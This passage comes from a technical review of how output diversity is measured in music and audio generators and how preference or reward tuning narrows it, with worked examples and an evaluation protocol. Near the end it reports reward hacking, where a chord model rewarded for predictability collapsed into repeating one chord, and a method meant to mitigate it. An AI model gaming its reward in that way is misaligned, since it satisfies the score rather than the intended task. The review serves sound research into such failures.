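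Keating and colleagues measured dynamics by calculating how much the loudness changes during each track, and then how much this figure varies from track to track. It varied less for all three models than for Jamendo, with every prompt strategy. Some real tracks changed more in loudness than any generated track, except for some that MusicGen produced from the blank prompt. Only 0.3% of MusicGen's tracks contained any silence, compared with 7.2% of Jamendo's, 8.4% of DiffRhythm's and 9.1% of ACE-Step's.

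Tempo was the exception, with the models' tempos at least as spread out as those of real music. MusicGen's were the most evenly spread.

For the CLAP embeddings of the same music, the table gives the average cosine distance between clips, combined over the prompt strategies, and the average similarity between a clip and its prompt.

| Source | Distance between clips | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
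| Real music (Song Describer) | 0.61 | – |
| DiffRhythm | 0.52 | 0.216 |
| MusicGen | 0.42 | 0.163 |
| ACE-Step | 0.33 | 0.245 |

Keating and colleagues note that ACE-Step, the newest of the three models, fits its prompts best and has the least varied output, which they call a troubling trend. Three models are too few to show a trend, and DiffRhythm has the second-best fit but the most varied output. ACE-Step's closer fit to its prompts also doesn't explain the low distance between its clips. By the formula from the previous section, its higher prompt similarity would shrink distances by only about 3% relative to MusicGen's, even if every clip had the same prompt.

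### Wide in tempo, narrow in CLAP

All of the models look narrower than real music by CLAP distance, but none do by tempo. These results are compatible because a generator can vary its tempo freely while using the same few instruments at the same steady loudness, and the results for instruments and dynamics suggest that something like this happened. CLAP also seems to respond more to timbre than to rhythm, so a wide range of tempos would add little to its distances.

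The tempo result is also the least reliable of the set. Keating and colleagues measured downbeats (the first beat of each bar) per minute, which mixes tempo with metre. A rock song in 4/4 at 120 beats per minute has 30 downbeats per minute, and so does a waltz at 90. They then divided by 60 and kept only the remainder, which puts rates of 59 and 61 at opposite ends of the scale. This step also doesn't correct the common error of detecting twice as many downbeats as there are, which would turn 28 into 56 but 32 into 4. Such errors spread the values out and may make a model's output look more varied than it is.

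The gap in CLAP distance has possible causes besides a narrower musical range. The real recordings seem to have kept their singing while the generated clips are instrumental, and voices could well increase the distances between real tracks in the embedding space. Clip lengths also differ, since MusicGen stops at 30 seconds, and a longer track has more time to add another instrument, change its loudness or fall silent.

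None of these results directly show the effect of tuning, because *MADlibs* does not compare a base model with its tuned version. It compares three models with different designs and training data, each at its default settings, so every difference between them also reflects guidance and temperature. Many of its prompts are artificial, and real users' requests may produce a different range of music.

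The design also does not measure variety within prompts, because it draws one clip per sampled prompt (see the section on variety within and across prompts). The existing clips could partly fill this gap. The keyword mix has only 64 prompts, so each must have about 156 clips on average, and the blank prompt has 10,000. Splitting the keyword clips by prompt would show how much each model varies when the prompt stays fixed.

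### Many clips from one prompt

Morse, Naderi and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Range Characterization of Open Text-to-Audio Models*, started from a fixed prompt instead. They borrowed expressive range analysis from video game research, where designers plot many computer-generated levels on two axes to see what a level generator can produce. Here each point is a sound, and a tight cluster means that the model keeps producing similar sounds.

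Their first example used the prompt "thunder", with 100 ten-second clips from each of two models. After listening to some of the clips, they chose two axes, when the loudest moment comes and how loud it is compared with the rest of the clip. Stable Audio Open usually produced a sharp thunderclap in the first two seconds. MMAudio mostly produced rain with muffled rumbling, and its loudest moments had no typical position. The plot shows a specific pattern in Stable Audio Open's output that an embedding distance would not identify.

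The same axes were nearly useless for other sounds. Morse and colleagues tried them on crying babies, dogs, door knocks, helicopters and rain, and only helicopters showed a clear pattern, because Stable Audio Open tended to generate fly-bys. So features that suit one prompt may not suit another. In music, for example, measuring when the drums enter might be informative for a dance track but meaningless for a piano solo.

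For a broader test, they generated 100 clips of each of 50 everyday sounds with each of three models, 15,000 clips in all, and extracted general features of pitch, loudness and timbre. The table shows the variance of these features relative to their variance in a collection of real recordings, which is set to 1.

| Model | Pitch | Loudness | Timbre | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio Open | 1.69 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
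| MMAudio | 1.26 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Stable Audio Open appears slightly more varied than real sound on average, but only because of pitch. Like the other two models, it is less varied than real sound in loudness and timbre. Morse and colleagues warn that errors can also raise variance, since a model that sometimes returns something other than a dog for "sound of dog" would appear to have a wider range.

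The experiment has 100 clips per prompt, but these variances pool all 50 sounds, so they measure total spread rather than diversity within each prompt. The separate plots for each prompt do show within-prompt diversity. In the rain plots, MMAudio's clips cluster tightly in pitch, loudness and timbre. Computing the variance for each sound separately and then averaging would give a within-prompt figure from the same data.

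### Errors in the extracted features

In both studies, generators looked at least as varied as real recordings in a feature that is hard to extract, tempo in one and pitch in the other. This may be a coincidence, but extraction errors would produce the same pattern. If the true tempos in a set have a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute and independent extraction errors have the same standard deviation, the measured tempos have a standard deviation of about 14.

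The tempo measure in *MADlibs* depends on downbeats detected by a beat tracker called Beat This. Ahn, Hwang and Jung (2025), in *AlignBeat*, tested the tracker on 993 tracks outside its training data. On a scale where 100 means no missed or false beats, it scored 89.1 for beats but only 78.3 for downbeats. Its downbeat score on a collection of classical music was 66.3. In another collection, it followed the beat correctly for 56% of the music by a strict standard, and for 85% by one that also accepts double tempo, half tempo and off-beats. *Beat this! Accurate beat tracking without DBN postprocessing* (2024), which introduced the tracker, stresses that beat tracking is not solved, even for rock and electronic music.

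Keys are hard to detect too. *S-KEY* (Kong, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) presents the detector that *MADlibs* used. It extends an earlier method that could not distinguish relative keys such as C major and A minor, which have the same seven notes. The detector has to choose one of 24 major and minor keys, even for music that is in neither a major nor a minor key.

Key detection errors can hide a complete lack of variety in keys. Suppose a generator writes everything in C major, and a detector labels 70% of the clips correctly and splits the rest equally among three related keys. The measured effective number of keys would be 2.6 instead of 1.

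Using the same tempo detector on a base model and its tuned version only partly removes the effect of detector errors, because tuning can change how often the detector fails. If listeners prefer a clear beat, a tuned model may produce music that is easier to track. The detector then makes fewer errors, so the measured tempos vary less even if the true tempos are as varied as before. A tester can check this by tapping along to a random sample of clips from both models and comparing the detector's error rates.

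### Features that nobody extracted

A set of named features covers only what someone chose to measure and could measure, whereas an encoder may pick up differences that its developers never thought of, such as a singer's breathiness or the tone of a guitar. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out that any such set of features is a small part of a possibly infinite number of musical characteristics. For example, ten songs in ten keys, at ten tempos and with different instruments could still share a melody, and *MADlibs* would not detect it. Researchers can add features, such as the entropy of the chords, which has been used in work on generators tuned to a reward.

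The survey also warns that a model could match real music perfectly on every feature by copying its training set. And if developers train a model to score well on a feature, that feature stops being a good measure of the music.

Even a complete list of features would not be enough if researchers measured each one separately. For example, a real collection might contain slow piano, fast piano, slow guitar and fast guitar pieces in equal numbers. A generator that produces only slow piano and fast guitar pieces, in equal numbers, would match the collection's distributions of tempo and instrument but miss half of the combinations. Counting combinations solves this for two or three features, but ten features with five categories each have nearly ten million combinations, far more than any study has clips. An embedding distance, despite its faults, at least compares whole clips.

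## Testing whether a score separates variety from quality

A lower diversity score after tuning is evidence of lost variety only if nothing else could have lowered it. Static, muffled sound and ignored prompts can all move the measures described so far. A score for the variety of clips from one prompt should therefore pass four checks:

- It falls when copies replace some of the clips.
- It stays the same when only the sound quality changes.
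- It doesn't rise when the model adds noise.
- It doesn't rise when the model stops following its prompts.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova's three axioms cover duplicates and distances, but not quality or prompts. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* constructs a measure that provably satisfies all three for points in Euclidean space. Adding an exact copy of a clip does not change the score, so the score depends on which clips occur, not how often. A model that returns a guitar song nine times and an organ song once scores the same as a model that returns each song five times. This is a drawback for studies of preference tuning, which may make a kind of music rare long before it disappears.

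A formula that uses only the distances between clips can't pass the other checks by itself. The encoder has to be insensitive to sound quality, and prompt-following needs a separate measurement.

Räisä and colleagues set an exact passing criterion for each of their checks, so that a program could decide the outcome. A tester can do the same with a base model's clips before comparing any models. Suppose each prompt has eight clips, all about equally far apart, and the tester replaces four of them with copies of the other four. Four of the 28 pairs now have distance 0, so the average distance should fall by 14%. The Vendi score would fall from 8 to 4 if the original clips had nothing in common. Next, the tester adds the same mild noise to every clip, which should barely change either score. Finally, the tester shuffles the clips among the prompts. The diversity scores will then rise, and the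 measure of fit to the prompt has to fall enough to show clearly that the clips no longer match their prompts.

### Four kinds of graded damage

Huang and colleagues ran controlled tests of this kind on music before they settled on the design of MAD. They made four series of eleven sets, each running from undamaged to badly damaged, mostly with 5,000 clips of 30 seconds per set:

- Noise: they added increasingly strong random noise to the songs in FMA-Pop.
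- Wrong notes: they shifted a growing share of the notes in digital scores, up to half of them, by as much as six semitones and 0.2 seconds, and then played the scores through a synthesizer.
- Short memory: MusicGen Small composed in blocks, with only the previous block as context, and the blocks shrank from 15 seconds to 1.
- Fewer prompts: MusicGen Small generated 5,000 clips from a pool of prompts that shrank from 2,500 to a single one.

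A good overall metric should give steadily worse scores along each series. Huang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of sets in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect order, around 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. The table shows averages over six encoders, with FMA-Pop as the reference set.

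| Measure | Noise | Wrong notes | Short memory | Fewer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| FAD's distance | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| KAD's distance | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| MAUVE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.23 | 0.39 |
| Density | 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.31 |

Recall follows the shrinking pool of prompts best, which supports using it as a measure of variety. But it also ranked all the noise levels correctly with every encoder. This was a strength for Huang and colleagues, who wanted a metric that reacts to any kind of damage, but it's a fault in a diversity score because noise doesn't change which songs are in the set. If recall falls after tuning, the cause could be worse sound. Coverage has the same problem. Kendall's τ ignores the size of a change, however, so recall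 would also get 1.00 if it changed only slightly at each noise level.

The averages hide large differences between encoders. The next table compares MAD, which uses MERT, with two versions of FAD. All three got 1.00 on noise.

| Metric | Wrong notes | Short memory | Fewer prompts | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAD with VGGish | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| FAD with CLAP | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
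| MAD | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize MAD's average of 0.84, compared with 0.49 for the usual FAD. MAD's whole lead comes from the test with wrong notes, where scores from FAD with VGGish tended to improve as more notes went wrong. When the pool of prompts shrank, MAD did no better than FAD. Of the 55 pairs formed from eleven sets, MAD got 11 wrong, FAD with VGGish 10, and FAD with CLAP only one. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer MAD for detecting a narrower range of music. All of these figures are also somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues used the results of these same tests to choose each encoder's layer and its way of combining moments in time.

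Some of the errors hardly matter. When the clips come from $N$ randomly chosen prompts, the expected cross-prompt spread is about $1 - 1/N$ of its full value, which is 80% with five prompts, 96% with 25 and 99% with 100. The pools of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500 prompts should therefore produce almost equally varied music, but confusing two of them is penalized as heavily as confusing 5 prompts with 2,500.

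The more serious limitation is that every pool in the series comes from the same generator. Clips from one prompt differ as much in the smallest pool as in the largest, so only variety across prompts shrinks. A metric could score a perfect 1.00 on this test and still fail to detect that a tuned model returns the same track for every salsa request.

Huang and colleagues repeated the tests using the least damaged set of each series as the reference instead of FMA-Pop. FAD, MAUVE, recall and coverage then put the sets in almost perfect order in all four series, with every encoder they used. This suggests using the base model's own clips as the reference when testing a tuned model. Recall and coverage would then estimate how much of the base model's range the tuned model still reaches, without the mismatch between generated music and a collection of pop songs. However, a change in sound quality,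 whether better or worse, would still count as a difference.

### Preferences between single clips

Huang and colleagues also collected MusicPrefs, a set of listeners' choices between clips from seven open music generators. Nine paid annotators judged 2,520 pairs of clips, 120 for each pair of models. Both clips in a pair came from the same prompt, which the annotators didn't see. They chose the clip with better fidelity and, separately, the one with better musicality, or declared a tie.

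MAD ranked 17 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order as the annotators, while FAD matched their order on 12 pairs with either VGGish or CLAP. Huang and colleagues call MAD's correlation statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.07 and the comparison covers only seven models.

As in the listening tests for MusicRL, each comparison used only one clip from each model, so this result is not evidence about variety. The annotators didn't see the prompts, so a generator could also ignore the prompts without being penalized. FAD with CLAP tracked the shrinking pool of prompts almost perfectly but matched these preferences poorly, so success on one task is little evidence of success on the other. *Music Arena*, a public platform where users type a prompt and compare the outputs of two systems, collects preferences in much the same way.

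A test of variety could use the clips from Huang and colleagues, who generated ten per prompt with each of the seven models. Listeners could compare four clips from one model with four from another and say which group is more varied.

### Listeners rate the variety of sound generators

In the evaluation of ARC, listeners were asked about variety. ARC is a method of further training that lets a diffusion-type sound generator work in 8 steps instead of 50. It adds a second network, the discriminator, that compares a generated clip with a real one for the same prompt. The generator learns to produce clips that the discriminator rates as more realistic than the real ones. The discriminator is also trained to tell correct prompts from shuffled ones, so that it takes the text into account as well as realism.

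The ARC team wanted to know whether this training reduced variety, as similar methods had done for images. They found no measure of variety among clips from one prompt, so they introduced CCDS, the average CLAP distance between such clips. They calculated it for 203 prompts with 24 clips each, which gives 276 pairs per prompt. They calculated recall and coverage from PaSST embeddings of 4,875 clips, each from a different caption.

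Fourteen listeners then rated diversity from 1 (identical) to 5 (diverse), as well as quality and fit to the prompt. They rated audio from Stable Audio Open, the ARC team's pre-trained model, and two 8-step versions of that model, one trained with ARC and one with Presto. The prompts included "latin funk drumset 115 BPM" and, for judging diversity, vague ones such as "water".

| | Stable Audio Open | Pre-trained model | ARC version | Presto version |
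|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDS | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Diversity, rated by listeners | 4.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Recall | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Coverage | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Quality, rated by listeners | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Fit to the prompt, rated by listeners | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Listeners found the ARC version the most varied and the Presto version the least, with a gap of 1.7 points on a five-point scale. Recall and coverage each differ by only 0.01 between these two versions, and recall is highest for the pre-trained model, which listeners placed third. Both measures may still be accurate, because they were computed with one clip per caption and so measure variety across prompts, while the listeners judged clips from the same prompt. But a developer who checked only recall and coverage would have seen almost no difference in variety between ARC and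 Presto.

CCDS ranks all four models in the same order as the listeners did. A random ranking would match with a probability of 1 in 24, so this is encouraging but modest support. The sizes of the gaps match much less well. Listeners rated Stable Audio Open 0.9 points above the pre-trained model, but the two models' CCDS scores differ by 0.01. The pre-trained model and the Presto version differ by 0.4 in the ratings and 0.08 in CCDS. CCDS can therefore suggest which of two models is more varied, but nobody can yet use the size of a drop in CCDS to predict how much of a drop listeners would notice.

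The Presto version also shows why quality ratings can't replace diversity ratings. Its output was less varied than the pre-trained model's, yet its average quality rating was higher, though not significantly. Its training objective may partly explain this. The objective includes the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{fast}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$, the same kind of term that keeps a preference-tuned model close to its base. This term heavily penalizes clips that the base model would almost never produce, but it penalizes omissions lightly. If the base model produces several kinds of clip with equal probability, dropping half of them adds only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the divergence.

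The pre-trained model learned from 6,330 hours of recordings from Freesound, a sound-sharing site, and generates sound effects and short loops of up to 12 seconds. All further training was meant to make the model faster. The experiment therefore supports CCDS as a measure of variety in short sounds, but it did not test whether preference tuning reduces variety or whether CCDS matches the variety people hear in whole pieces of music.

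### When CCDS rises for the wrong reason

The ARC team also trained a version without the shuffled-prompt exercise and ran Stable Audio Open in far fewer steps than usual. CCDS rose sharply in both cases.

| Model | CCDS | CLAP similarity to the prompt | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC version | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| ARC without shuffled prompts | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Stable Audio Open, 100 steps | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
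| Stable Audio Open, 8 steps | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Without the shuffled prompts, the generator largely stopped following the text and produced all kinds of sounds. Stable Audio Open at 8 steps had the highest CCDS of the four generators, but it was the worst by every other measure in the table. CCDS therefore badly fails the check on ignored prompts, and a developer who used it alone to choose a model would pick this one.

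Both failures show up in the similarity between clips and prompts, and in coverage. Prompt similarity also raises a question about the ARC version itself, which scores 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the pre-trained model. Listeners rated its fit to the prompt slightly lower too, though not significantly so, and the ARC team acknowledge that its extra variety may be connected with this. By the formula from the section on embeddings, the direct effect of lowering the similarity from 0.30 to 0.27 is roughly to stretch the distances between clips by about 2%, which would raise CCDS from 0.34 to 0.35. CCDS actually rose to 0.41, so most of the increase must have another source, which could be real variety or sounds that don't match the prompt.

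Evans and colleagues built Stable Audio 3 on ARC and could have repeated the measurement on music, but they report neither CCDS nor any other measure of diversity. They report FAD, similarity to the prompt, generation time, and ratings of quality, relevance and musicality from 14 listeners.

This leaves an important question open, because Stable Audio 3 differs from the earlier ARC model in two ways that could reduce variety. Before adversarial training, the model learns to reproduce outputs that a copy of itself generated with a guidance strength of 5, so the effect of guidance becomes part of the model. During adversarial training, an extra term rewards clips whose CLAP embedding is close to the prompt's. Evans and colleagues say this term prevents mode collapse by keeping the generator aligned with the text. It may well stop the model from producing the same music for every prompt, but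 it doesn't reward differences between clips from the same prompt.

### Weighting variety by quality

Since high diversity can come from bad clips, one option is to build quality into the score. Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, multiply the Vendi score by the average quality of the clips:

$$\text{qVS} = \Big(\frac1n\sum_i s_i\Big)\times \text{Vendi},$$

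where $s_i$ is the quality of clip $i$. They interpret the result as the effective number of high-quality items, which makes most sense if quality runs from 0 to 1. They developed the score for choosing which molecules or materials to test next.

Nguyen and Dieng rejected multiplying each similarity $K_{ij}$ by the quality of both items, which may seem more natural, because the score would not reliably rise with quality. For example, two unrelated clips, both of quality 1, have a Vendi score of 2. If one clip improves to quality 3, the weighted eigenvalues become 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling, and the score falls to 1.38.

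Multiplying by the average rating avoids that problem, but it requires a quality scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose model A has an average rating of 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a Vendi score of 4, while model B has an average rating of 3.5 and a Vendi score of 5.5. Model B scores higher, 19.25 to 18. Rescaling the same ratings to run from 0 to 1 puts model A ahead, 3.50 to 3.44.

Reward models make this worse because only the differences between their scores are meaningful. If the average reward is negative, multiplying diversity by it would give a more varied set a lower score than a repetitive one. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) notes that the weighted score makes sense only when average quality is not negative, and reports 0 where it was negative. Negative averages can easily occur in music. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, the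 average reward was −0.392 for the original generator and +0.533 after all the tuning stages.

Weighting also doesn't fully solve the problem of broken clips. The model that returns one rock song eight times and static twice has a Vendi score of 1.65. If the song has quality 1 and static has quality 0, the average quality is 0.8 and the weighted score is 1.32. A model that returned only the song would score 1, so the faulty model still scores higher. Discarding clips below a quality threshold and calculating the ordinary Vendi score of the rest is safer, and gives 1 in both cases. Nguyen and Dieng do something similar when they judge a search by the Vendi score of its successful finds alone. The share of discarded clips should also be reported, since a model with only a few usable clips could otherwise score well.

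### Quality–variety curves

Combining quality and variety into a single number also hides differences between models. A model with a quality of 0.9 and a Vendi score of 4 has the same product, 3.6, as one with a quality of 0.6 and a Vendi score of 6, but few users would regard the two as interchangeable. Plotting quality against variety shows the difference.

One point per model is not enough to compare two models, because developers can raise the guidance strength to trade variety for quality without any tuning. The tester can generate clips from the base model at several strengths and draw a curve through the results.

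| Model | Guidance strength | Quality | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| Base | 2 | 3.7 | 0.43 |
| Base | 3 | 4.0 | 0.38 |
| Base | 5 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| Tuned | 1 | 4.0 | 0.30 |

At equal quality, tuning reduces average distance by 0.08. The base model needs a guidance strength of 3 to match the tuned model's quality, and its average distance at that setting is 0.38. The reduction looks larger, at 0.20, when the models are compared without guidance, because the base model's quality is lower there. If the tuned model's point were on the base model's curve, tuning would have achieved nothing that a higher guidance strength couldn't. If the tuned model's quality were 4.3, which the base model never reaches, the curve couldn't be used to judge whether the gain was worth the lost variety. The tuned model needs its own curve too, since a lower guidance strength or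 a higher temperature might restore some variety with little loss of quality.

These curves are useful only if the quality scores are accurate. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Audiobox Aesthetics predicts listeners' choices in MusicPrefs. The predictor's best attribute, usefulness, matched listeners' choice of the more musical clip in 62.3% of decided pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. No attribute exceeded 59.1% for fidelity. The predictor also gave four of the five generators higher average enjoyment scores than the human recordings in MusicCaps. A tuned model may get higher automatic quality scores without sounding better to listeners, especially if the same predictor supplied its reward. Listeners should therefore rate quality for at least a few points on each curve.

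### A protocol for comparing a base model with its tuned version

No single study has combined all of the steps below, but most of them have a precedent.

1. **Choose the prompts in advance.** Both models get the same few hundred prompts, some vague and some detailed, none of them from the tuning data. If the prompts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.09, as the short prompts did in the test by Huh and colleagues, the average over 200 prompts has a standard error of about 0.006. With ten prompts it is nearly 0.03, which could hide a substantial loss.

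2. **Generate several clips per prompt.** Each clip of a prompt needs its own random noise. Diffusion models with the same internal format can share the noise, so that the base model's third clip and the tuned model's third clip start from the same point. This removes some of the chance differences between the models.

3. **Match the guidance, the number of steps, the length and the loudness.** *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* is a good model here. It compares its tuning stages on the same 100 prompts with a guidance strength of 4.0, 25 steps and a loudness of −16.5 LUFS, a standard unit of perceived loudness. It doesn't measure diversity, though. Length matters because it can change the kind of music. When Evans and colleagues asked for tracks of over six minutes, Stable Audio 3 tended towards ambient or classical music regardless of the prompt. Guidance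 can't always match. They ran their base models at a strength of 7 and the finished models without guidance, since the training had already built it in. In such a case, the base model's quality–variety curve replaces the matched setting.

4. **Check that the clips fit their prompts.** CLAP similarity is the usual measure, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt is missing. *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (2026) adds a concept coverage score. A language model that accepts audio answers yes or no for each concept in the prompt, such as a genre or an instrument. The tester can calculate diversity for all the clips and again for those that pass. If the tuned model's advantage vanishes among the clips that pass, it came from ignored prompts. The Vendi score needs equal numbers of clips from both models in this second calculation, while the average distance does not.

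5. **Measure a floor and a ceiling.** The floor is the average distance between altered copies of one clip, as in the scaled diversity from the section on embeddings. The ceiling here is the average distance between clips from different prompts, which requires no extra generation. In the ARC experiment, the two models that had largely stopped following their prompts scored 0.57 and 0.60, so the ceiling there was probably near 0.6, and the pre-trained model's 0.34 was a little over halfway up from zero. Both models need the same ceiling, taken from the base model. If a tuned model made similar music for every prompt, its own ceiling would fall along with its score, and the loss would disappear from the comparison.

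6. **Resample the prompts.** The bootstrap over whole prompts, from the section on the Vendi score, supplies the error bars. With a few thousand redraws, the middle 95% of the differences between the two models is the range to report, along with a plot of the differences for the individual prompts.

7. **Ask listeners about sets of clips.** Each listener hears a few clips from one model and a few from the other, all from the same prompt and in random order, and says which group is more varied. The instructions have to explain that the question concerns differences between the clips, not changes within them. Quality and fit to the prompt need separate questions. With 100 independent decided comparisons, one model needs at least 61 votes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. Many votes from a few listeners aren't independent, so recruiting more people helps more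 than asking the same ones again.

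## What has been measured in generators tuned to a reward

A reward can narrow a generator's output even when training works as intended. This follows from the best solution to the standard objective, which the introduction to preference tuning gave without proof.

### When a reward narrows the output

For one prompt, training tries to maximize the average reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$. The solution given earlier, with its rescaling factor $Z$ written out, is

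$$p^{*}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta\ln\frac{p^{*}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} + \beta\ln Z$. Putting that into the objective leaves

$$\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^{*}).$$

The first term is the same for every $p$. The KL term is never negative and is zero only if $p = p^{*}$, so $p^{*}$ is the best solution.

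Suppose a prompt allows three styles that the base model produces equally often, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

| | Share of style scoring 0 | Share of style scoring 1 | Share of style scoring 2 | Average reward | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Best solution, $\beta = 1$ | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 2.3 |
| Best solution, $\beta = 0.25$ | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 1.1 |

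At $\beta = 0.25$ the generator gets nearly the maximum reward and produces almost no variety of style. The same arithmetic applies to songs within a style, so a reward that scores some rock songs higher than others also reduces the variety of rock songs.

Tuning can instead make the mix of styles more even if the base model favours one style and the reward favours the rare ones. With base shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, rewards of 0, 2 and 2, and $\beta = 1$, the effective number of styles rises from 1.9 to 3.0.

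A reward can also shift the output without narrowing it. Suppose each clip's embedding is a single number $x$, normally distributed in the base model with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the reward is $x$, the best solution at $\beta = 1$ has mean 1, and the standard deviation stays at 1. If the reward is $-x^2/2$, which peaks at $x = 0$, the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation falls to 0.71 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.45 at $\beta = 0.25$. The first tuned model has lost no variety, yet its Fréchet distance from the base model is 1.00. The second model's distance is only 0.09 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.31 at $\beta = 0.25$.

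### Piano pieces tuned to an aesthetics score

In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) tuned a small piano music generator that outputs notes instead of audio. Its prompts contain only a time signature and a tempo. During tuning, a synthesizer plays each piece, and Audiobox Aesthetics predicts how much people would enjoy the first ten seconds. At each step, the generator produces eight pieces for each of eight prompts, and the training algorithm, GRPO, makes pieces more likely if they score above the average for their prompt. The main run used $\beta = 0.04$ and took 200 steps, or 50 minutes on one graphics card.

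Fourteen people from a computer science department rated excerpts from this model about 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale than excerpts from the base model. Its pieces had fewer pauses, and each tended to cover a wider range of pitch and loudness, but variety within a piece doesn't show whether the pieces differ from one another. The number of notes per piece became more uniform, settling around 70. Some of the base model's variation in note count came from pieces with hardly any notes, and a few of its outputs in the listening test were completely silent, so losing part of that variation was an improvement.

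Jonason and colleagues then trained for 1,000 steps, once with the same penalty and once with none. Predicted enjoyment rose further, and they concluded that diversity had dropped dramatically. Their evidence is a set of piano rolls (grids of pitch against time) averaged over the first 16 beats of 1,000 pieces from random prompts. If many pieces have the same notes in the same places, a pattern stands out in the average, which would otherwise be a blur. These patterns became more distinct with more aggressive tuning.

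This picture is persuasive but hard to use as a measurement. It gives no score, so readers cannot compare the loss of diversity with that in another study. A sharper pattern could also come from pieces that share a key and a regular beat but have different tunes. Copies of one piece in twelve keys, meanwhile, would blur together and look varied.

The picture gives some information about variety within prompts, even though each piece had its own random prompt, because the within-prompt spread $W$ can't be larger than the total spread $T$. If the pieces had become nearly identical across all prompts, they would also be nearly identical within each prompt.

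The length of training seems to matter so much here because the penalty is weak. GRPO divides differences in reward by their standard deviation within each group. By the formula above, the best solution with $\beta = 0.04$ therefore favours a piece by a factor of roughly $e^{25}$, or 72 billion, over one whose reward is one standard deviation lower. A model that still writes varied music after 200 steps is far from that solution, and it keeps its variety mostly because training stopped. Listeners heard only the 200-step model, and there is no figure for how much variety it had lost.

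### Chords for a live melody

*Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) tuned a model that plays chords while someone else plays a melody. The model must choose each chord before it receives the melody note that sounds at the same time. The melody serves as the prompt, and the output is again notes, not audio. The reward models learned to tell matching melodies and chords from mismatched ones, without using human preferences. Their scores still agreed well with ten musicians' judgments in a listening test.

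To measure rhythmic variety, Wu and colleagues collected the lengths of all the chords a model played to many test melodies and computed their entropy. The last column of the table gives this entropy as an effective number of chord lengths.

| Model | Melody notes that belong to the chord | Entropy of chord lengths | Effective number of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37% | 2.21 | 9.1 |
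| Rewards, with a pull towards the base model | 46% | 1.56 | 4.8 |
| Teacher only, no reward models | 46% | 1.80 | 6.0 |
| Rewards and teacher (ReaLchords) | 48% | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| The same, with extra rewards for short passages | 54% | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Human accompaniments | 71% | 2.19 | 8.9 |

The second row is the most direct test of the standard objective, because its penalty is for diverging from the model that tuning started from. The effective number of chord lengths fell by almost half. Human accompaniments are about as varied as the base model's, so the tuned model's accompaniments were also less varied than human ones.

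ReaLchords itself replaces that penalty with a pull towards a teacher, a second model that is given the whole melody in advance. Together with some simple penalties for faults such as long silences, this pull accounts for about half of ReaLchords's loss of entropy. Learning from a teacher also made the output of Presto's sound generator less varied, so a drop in diversity after tuning isn't necessarily caused by the reward. The figures for ReaLchords are also imprecise. Over three training runs, the 95% interval for its entropy was 1.35 ± 0.30, which overlaps with most of the other tuned versions but not with the base model.

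The tuned model tended to hold chords for two or four beats. Wu and colleagues read this as a preference for safe choices, but chord length is only one feature, and a song that changes chords every two beats can still have interesting harmony.

The most complete collapse in this literature came from a failed experiment in the same project. Instead of the usual reward models, the team used models trained to predict chords, and rewarded chords to which these models assigned high probability. The generator ended up repeating a single chord. This makes sense because once a chord has sounded a few times, another repetition is easy to predict, so rewarding predictability is close to rewarding repetition directly.

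### A discriminator that restores variety

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, from an overlapping team, continues this work and measures variety with the Vendi score. Its method, GAPT, adds a discriminator trained to distinguish the model's chord sequences from real ones. The generator receives an extra reward of $-\ln(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the sequence is real.

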